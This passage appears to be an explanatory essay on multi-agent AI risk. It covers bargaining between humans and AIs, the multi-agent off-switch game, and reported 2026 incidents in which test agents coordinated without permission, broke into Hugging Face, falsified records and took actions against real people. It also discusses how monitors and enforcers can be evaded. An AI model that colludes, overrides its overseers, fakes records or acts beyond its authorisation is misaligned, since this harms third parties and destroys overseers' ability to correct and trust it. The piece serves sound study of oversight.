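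Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs separate, or humans could give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. The two sides could also publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. But an AI, unlike a city's inhabitants, could have copies elsewhere, so it might lose little if a cluster were destroyed.

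Goldstein doesn't apply this analysis to AIs that are far stronger than humans. People who step on anthills don't bargain with the ants, because the ants can't do them much harm by fighting. A negotiated peace therefore requires that humans can still do serious damage and that both sides know it.

### What humans could still sell

Humans might have something to sell even if AIs were better at every job. Suppose that in an hour, an AI running on one chip can do either $1,000 worth of research or ten server repairs, while a human can do one repair. The AI gives up $100 worth of research for each repair it does, so it gains by paying a human anything less than that to do the repair. Economists say that the human has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning that the human gives up less valuable work than the AI does for each one.

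The human's wage depends on how scarce chips are. If AIs can build and run more chips for $5 an hour each, they will keep adding them until an extra hour of chip time is worth only about $5. Suppose the human has to earn $2 an hour to survive.

| Value of an hour on a chip | Most an AI would pay for a repair | Human's hourly pay minus living costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100.00 | $98.00 |
| $20 | $2.00 | $0 |
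| $5 | $0.50 | −$1.50 |

The human has a comparative advantage in every row but starves in the last one. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from some trade, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on.

Salib and Goldstein add that trade depends on which resource limits the AIs. Humans can live without advanced chips, so AIs short of chips may be glad to hire humans. But humans need energy, and AIs short of energy would do better to take it. Salib and Goldstein hope that powerful AIs would solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power. The same AIs might also end the chip shortage that kept human wages high.

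Land raises a similar problem. Suppose a field that feeds one person rents for $500 a year, and AIs offer $50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The owner will rent it to the AIs unless food grown there can bring in at least as much. Someone who owns two such fields can farm one and rent out the other, but someone who lives on wages may no longer be able to afford food.

Owners are safe only if the AIs pay rent instead of seizing the land. If the AIs also gain $1,000 a year from the owner's work, they would still be $49,000 a year better off seizing the field. They would prefer to pay rent only if they expected to lose at least that much through resistance or punishment by other agents.

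A common objection to the idea that humans could benefit from trade with stronger agents is that orangutans have gained nothing from human trade, though they do some things better than humans. Humans don't hire them, and clear their forests when the land is worth more for something else. One reply is that humans, unlike orangutans, can make contracts and own property. That difference may not be enough. If explaining a repair to a human and checking the result took an AI longer than doing the repair without help, the AI wouldn't hire the human at any wage.

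Stronger agents could also persuade humans to accept bad deals, so trade might hurt humans even if it were always voluntary. Most American states let children cancel their contracts, and humans dealing with superintelligences might need similar protection. Humans could live on wages only if AIs stayed short of some resource that human workers don't need, and if hiring and supervising humans cost less than using machines.

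### Humans in a coalition

One reader of an online introduction to Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that the paper treats humans and AIs as two united parties. Goldstein replied that the AIs need only act together well enough to compete with human states. But if the AIs' goals differ, some might side with humans against other AIs.

A weak ally can matter a great deal when the strong are evenly matched. Suppose AIs A and B each have 45% of all military strength, humans have the other 10%, and any side with more than half wins. Neither AI can win alone, but either can win with humans' help. Humans are then as useful an ally to A as B would be, though B has more than four times their strength. If A had 51%, it could win alone and wouldn't need them.

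In general, humans can decide the outcome only if their strength is greater than the gap between the two AIs. With 10% of the total strength, they can decide a contest between AIs with 49% and 41%. With 0.1%, they matter only if the AIs are almost exactly equal. With more AIs, there would be more contests that might be close, but also more potential allies to choose instead of humans.

Being needed in a conflict between two AIs, A and B, doesn't guarantee humans a lasting share of the winnings. If A promises humans 10% for helping it defeat B, B can offer A 95% to change sides, which would leave both AIs better off than if A won with human help. If A stays loyal and defeats B, it no longer needs humans and may break its promise. For a coalition to protect them, humans would need either allies that can make binding commitments before the fighting starts or a balance of power that lasts afterwards.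 An ally that shared human values would be far more reliable, because its loyalty wouldn't depend on how useful humans were.

### Humans as bystanders

Superintelligences might harm humans without having any quarrel with them. Suppose that in a war between two AIs, A and B, each would lose 10 units of value and humans would lose 500. If neither AI cares about humans, the range of deals that both prefer to war is 20 units wide, the same as if no humans existed, so the human losses give them no extra reason to make peace.

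Even a little concern for humans could change this. If A gives human losses a tenth of the weight of its own, its loss from war rises from 10 to 60, and the range widens to 70. But B could exploit A's concern. If A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, it would now accept almost nothing rather than fight. A would be less likely to go to war, but it might end up with few resources to protect humans.

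Goldstein points out that an attack on an AI could also kill many people, because data centres may be inside cities. Two warring AIs would have similar things to lose, so they might find it easier to limit a war with each other than with humans. An agreement to spare data centres would help protect the people living around them, but if it covered only computers, it would still allow attacks on the farms and water supplies that humans need.

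Humans without powerful allies would survive such a war only if the AIs' own interests kept the fighting away from people. Building data centres far from cities would help, as long as the AIs had no other reason to attack places where people live.

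## What many interacting agents mean for oversight

Humans living among stronger agents would be safer if they could still correct an agent or shut it down. Developers mostly check for this by testing one agent at a time, but a group can be unsafe even if every member passes. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. No single agent's work looked like an attack, so Anthropic's monitoring missed it.

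In that case, humans planned the division of work. Agents can also become harder to control because of how they respond to one another, even if nobody intends it.

### When an agent waits for approval

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a single agent that wants what its human wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. It counts as corrigible if it estimates that waiting is at least as good as either alternative.

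Suppose an agent's action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the human always decides correctly, asking first is worth 1.5, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the human decides wrongly 30% of the time, asking first is worth only 0.9, so the agent acts without asking.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact threshold for an agent whose beliefs follow a bell curve. Let μ be the value the agent expects from the action, σ the spread of its beliefs about that value, and β the human's irrationality. The human allows an action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). When β is close to zero, the human almost always decides correctly, and when β is very large, the human might as well toss a coin. The agent waits if

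|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2, so an agent will wait if it expects 1.5 from the action, act if it expects 3, and switch itself off if it expects −3.

| Spread of beliefs (σ) | Human's irrationality (β) | The agent waits if μ is between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 and 0.125 |

An agent that defers to a human only because it wants what the human wants will defer less as it becomes more confident in its own judgement or less confident in the human's. Both changes seem likely in a superintelligence. An agent with a different goal would lack even this reason to defer.

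### Two agents that would each wait alone

Suppose one human oversees two agents, and each takes one action. If the effects of the two actions simply add up, the second agent's action can't change which of the first agent's options is best, because it adds the same amount to the value of each.

This holds even when both agents wait. The human allows both actions with a probability proportional to e^((u₁+u₂)/β), which equals e^(u₁/β) times e^(u₂/β), so the human in effect makes two separate decisions. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when effects are additive, a group of any number of agents is corrigible if and only if each agent is individually corrigible.

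The main example shows how this fails when the agents' effects aren't additive. A company has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by an agent, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40–60, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

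The table shows what the agents expect when both are running, with Agent 1 first in each pair. Switching off is worse for either agent than the options shown.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If Agent 2 waits, Agent 1 gains 0.02 by acting instead of waiting. Agent 2 can foresee this, and once Agent 1 acts, Agent 2 also does better by acting. Both therefore override the manager, although each expects to do much better if both wait. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

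These agents have the same goal, the company's profit, and disagree only about the facts. Agents with different goals could have stronger reasons to pre-empt each other. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each system should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is more than one in three, but in a crisis it might not be that confident.

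Agents can stop waiting when their effects are even slightly non-additive. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its action, but its action and another agent's together produce a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55 on average, which is over the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with many other ways of combining the agents' effects, and regard the additive case as the exception.

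Their model has one human, fixed beliefs, and agents that choose simultaneously without communicating. Communication could help agents agree to wait, or agree not to. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found, in an earlier model, that when two agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent can become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, so a more rational supervisor doesn't always make a group easier to oversee.

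As one remedy, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the agents' combined effect is close to the sum of their individual effects. This would presumably mean keeping their work separate. OpenAI meant to keep its agents separate in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the agents found one another.

### What happened at OpenAI and AISI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for other agents in a software service they all used. They pooled their discoveries, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

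Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Many of these figures are estimates, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and those agents were often unreliable.

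The agents' main goal was to find out how the tests were scored. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. Their attack on another company did not improve their scores.

The agents also influenced one another's judgement. One hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But agents sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another told it not to. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, so there was more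 resistance than Anderson knew of.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often released products would attack infrastructure, but much better evidence that a test of single agents can turn into an unplanned test of a group.

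The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

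Most of the 19 actions came from one agent working alone, but there was some coordination. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI was testing the agents separately, but separate runs are not independent if one agent can leave things for another to find.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse. It can't yet say whether the agents understood that the people they targeted were real, and it has found no evidence of lasting harm.

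### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

These reports document agents coordinating without permission. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, conjectures that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a modest goal can often achieve it alone, but one with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that acquires an ambitious goal also has more reason to spread it. And if developers or accidents break up some groups, those that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden.

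The OpenAI incident fits the idea about recruitment, since agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. It gives less support to the idea that goals grow. Some agents put aside their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, but as Anderson acknowledges, the group as a whole stayed focused on passing its tests.

The evidence about survival is ambiguous. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that held the message board and wiped the board without realising its significance. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July. This shows persistence, but a persistent group needn't be ambitious. OpenAI had rebuilt the service after heavy use by agents made it crash, so the agents' demand for resources had drawn attention to it. If ambitious groups are easier to notice, breaking up the groups that humans notice would favour modest ones. A superintelligent group might be both ambitious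 and well hidden, so the conjecture is more plausible for superintelligences than for current models.

### Tests on whole populations

If groups of agents behave differently from their members, an obvious remedy is to test groups, but developers rarely do. According to Anderson, the only group tests in the reports developers publish with new models are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

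An experiment by Anthropic shows that testing agents separately can miss what they would find as a group. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. However, the group used about four times as much computation and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the separate agents weren't told to look. In the places that both searched, the group and the separate agents used about the same amount of computation per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so tests on separate agents would have been a poor guide to which flaws a group could find.

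Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules, so that any difference in the results comes from the rules. Testers would also need to vary the mix of agents in each population, since Grok agents in Emergence World committed far fewer crimes in a mixed population than in one made up only of Grok agents.

Testing groups of agents can reveal dangers that individual tests miss, but it can't establish that every group is safe, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models need ten individual tests, but they can form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, even if no group contains two copies of the same model. Each group could also behave differently under other rules or with more members.

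### Monitors that don't share the agents' flaws

A monitor watches agents while they work, so it can catch problems that no test anticipated. OpenAI had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't used them in the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging. However, OpenAI has refined its monitoring methods using knowledge of the incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

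A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss a plan that several agents share, as the espionage case showed. It needs to combine the records, and the records have to be accurate. The agents in the OpenAI incident researched ways to falsify their records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of one model tend to fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% get past both.

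The main reason to mix model families is that copies of the same model behave alike, but models from rival developers may also be similar. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites research that found that language models are alike even across families. Mixing families should still help, but perhaps less than the calculation for independent monitors suggests. Monitors can also influence each other, so Törnberg suggests that reviewers record their judgements before they see anyone else's.

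### Knowing who is responsible for an agent

Monitoring is of limited use if nobody knows whose agent has misbehaved. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead them. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and impostors could fool them. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret that a stranger had asked it to keep. Agents also picked up unsafe practices from one another. The study was designed to find failures rather than measure how common they are, and its setup didn't follow some of the software's security recommendations.

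Better identification could prevent some of these failures. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity one of its priorities in February 2026. An identity that belongs only to the agent isn't enough, because an agent can be copied or replaced. Törnberg therefore argues that every agent's actions must be traceable to a person or organisation accountable for them.

Liability depends on being able to trace harm to the company responsible. Suppose a company can gain $1 million by using an agent that causes $10 million of harm. If courts can trace the harm to the company only 5% of the time, the company expects to pay $500,000 and has a reason to go ahead. If they can trace it 20% of the time, the company expects to pay $2 million and does better to use a safer agent. The evidence so far mainly shows that agents need reliable identities. There is little evidence about how much harm an identity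 system would prevent.

### Rules with penalties attached

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that outside rules can restrain a group. The paper simulates Cournot markets, in which companies choose how much to produce and prices fall as total production rises. The companies could collude by dividing the markets between them.

Suppose two companies can each make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total number of units made of it. If they compete in both markets, each makes 4 units of each product, the price is 4, and each company earns 32. If each takes one market for itself, it makes 6 units, charges 6 and earns 36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit, and the companies can divide the markets this way without communicating.

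A penalty that costs each company more than 4 on average would make this unprofitable. If the enforcer detects it only half the time, the penalty must be more than 8.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote a public rulebook that listed permitted behaviour, penalties, and how an offender could return to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. The researchers compared this arrangement with a market without rules and with one where the agents' instructions simply prohibited collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using six pairings of models.

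Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules but only 5.6% (5 of 90) with enforced rules. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions gave no reliable improvement. These results came from a set of pairings that included models from different providers. But the enforcer could see all the market results and knew what form of collusion to look for. Deployed agents might find a form that the rules didn't cover.

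### Institutions for larger populations

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed applying similar ideas much more broadly, in an approach they called distributional AGI safety. They started from the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from many specialised agents working together, rather than from one system. They proposed markets that make good behaviour profitable, identities that agents can't forge, and records that agents can't alter.

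Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on that proposal in *Institutional AI*, a companion to the market study with the same main title. They argue that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion through repeated dealings, and that audits of single agents won't detect this. They therefore propose keeping the usual safety training and adding institutions that change the agents' incentives.

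Asaria and colleagues think any large population of agents will organise itself, as OpenAI's did, so designers should provide institutions before the agents invent their own. They have built a research society of about ten thousand agents. Lead researchers compete for computing power by submitting proposals to a panel of AI judges. A human "mayor" controls the budget and calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. Agents that check results never exchange messages with the agents whose results they check.

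In an early round, one group of agents reported a way to train a language model with about 30% less computing power. Other groups tested the underlying claim and didn't all agree, which suggests that their checks were more than a formality. But Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their society with an unorganised population with the same resources, and they list collusion as an open problem. The agents also had a common purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that want to defeat one another.

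Törnberg recommends that institutions separate the agents that produce work from those that judge it, provide a way to appeal, and let humans set the overall purpose. He warns, however, that agents might meet the formal requirements without achieving what they were meant to achieve. For instance, agents that must review others' work before publishing their own may write superficial reviews or trade favourable ones.

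Rules also need someone with the power to enforce them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) treats agents governed by a single organisation as a separate case. AISI governed all the agents in its runs and ended every run within an hour of the first alert. Nobody could do the same in a market where thousands of companies run their own agents.

### Training aims that conflict

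Developers could also try to train agents that need less restraint. The trouble is that training that prevents one failure may encourage another.

| Training agents to | May help prevent | May encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Work as a team | Miscoordination | Collusion and deference to a group |
| Resist exploitation | Losses to dishonest rivals | Conflict and resistance to correction |
| Distrust other agents | The spread of harmful goals | Ignoring justified warnings |

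The OpenAI incident supports the first row. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a task, and it believes agents began communicating without permission because they applied this training where they shouldn't have. Anderson adds that if training also rewards short messages, agents may develop a way of communicating that humans find hard to read.

Competitive training could teach an agent to protect itself from rivals by resisting changes to its goal more strongly, which would also make it harder for humans to correct. If developers instead reward each member of a team for its own contribution, members may claim credit for work they didn't do or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

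Adding a monitor to training doesn't necessarily prevent misbehaviour. If undetected misbehaviour still earns a reward, training favours agents that hide it better. Anderson worries that agents could even learn to collude against the monitor.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training would have helped the agent that resumed its attack when another agent told it to. But general distrust of other agents could also have made an agent ignore another agent's objection to emailing a real person.

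One option is to let any agent tell another to stop, but let only someone with verified authority tell it to go further. This would work well among agents that share a goal, but if their goals differ, an agent could abuse the rule by telling a rival to stop whenever the rival was winning. Agents would then have to judge which objections were sincere, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

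Even successful cooperation can conflict with oversight. In Anthropic's experiment with three incompatible rewrites of a program, some agents made peace by giving up on what their users had asked for.

### When agents are more capable than their overseers

Tests lose much of their value if agents can recognise them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can already change their behaviour when they infer that someone is testing them. A failed test would still reveal a real danger, but a group of superintelligences might pass only because it recognised the test.

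Humans may also be too slow to monitor such agents. After one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the affected work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. During the July incident, agents exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half-hour. Superintelligences could do far more in that time. Faster AI monitors could keep up, but humans would then depend on AIs to check other AIs, and the AIs might collude.

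Liability stays useful longer in one respect, because it influences companies before they release an agent and doesn't require anyone to outwit the agent. But a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $100 trillion of harm than from causing $1 trillion, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters. It also can't deter an agent that has escaped its owner's control.

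Enforced rules are more promising in theory. A penalty changes a superintelligence's incentives as much as a simple program's, provided that the agent cares about what it would lose. But the enforcer must be able to detect violations, and the agents must be unable to disable it. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters, so even current models can sometimes take over the systems meant to contain them. An enforcer would need to run on separate hardware, keep its own records, and be able to cut off the agents' resources even if they tried to stop it. No one knows how long these safeguards would work against superintelligences.

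Humans have more control over what they allow agents to become. They can limit how many agents run, what those agents can reach, and how quickly developers make them more capable. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Humans can impose such limits without understanding every plan a superintelligence makes, but they have to do so early and respond to warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the service's crash in July didn't know the board existed.
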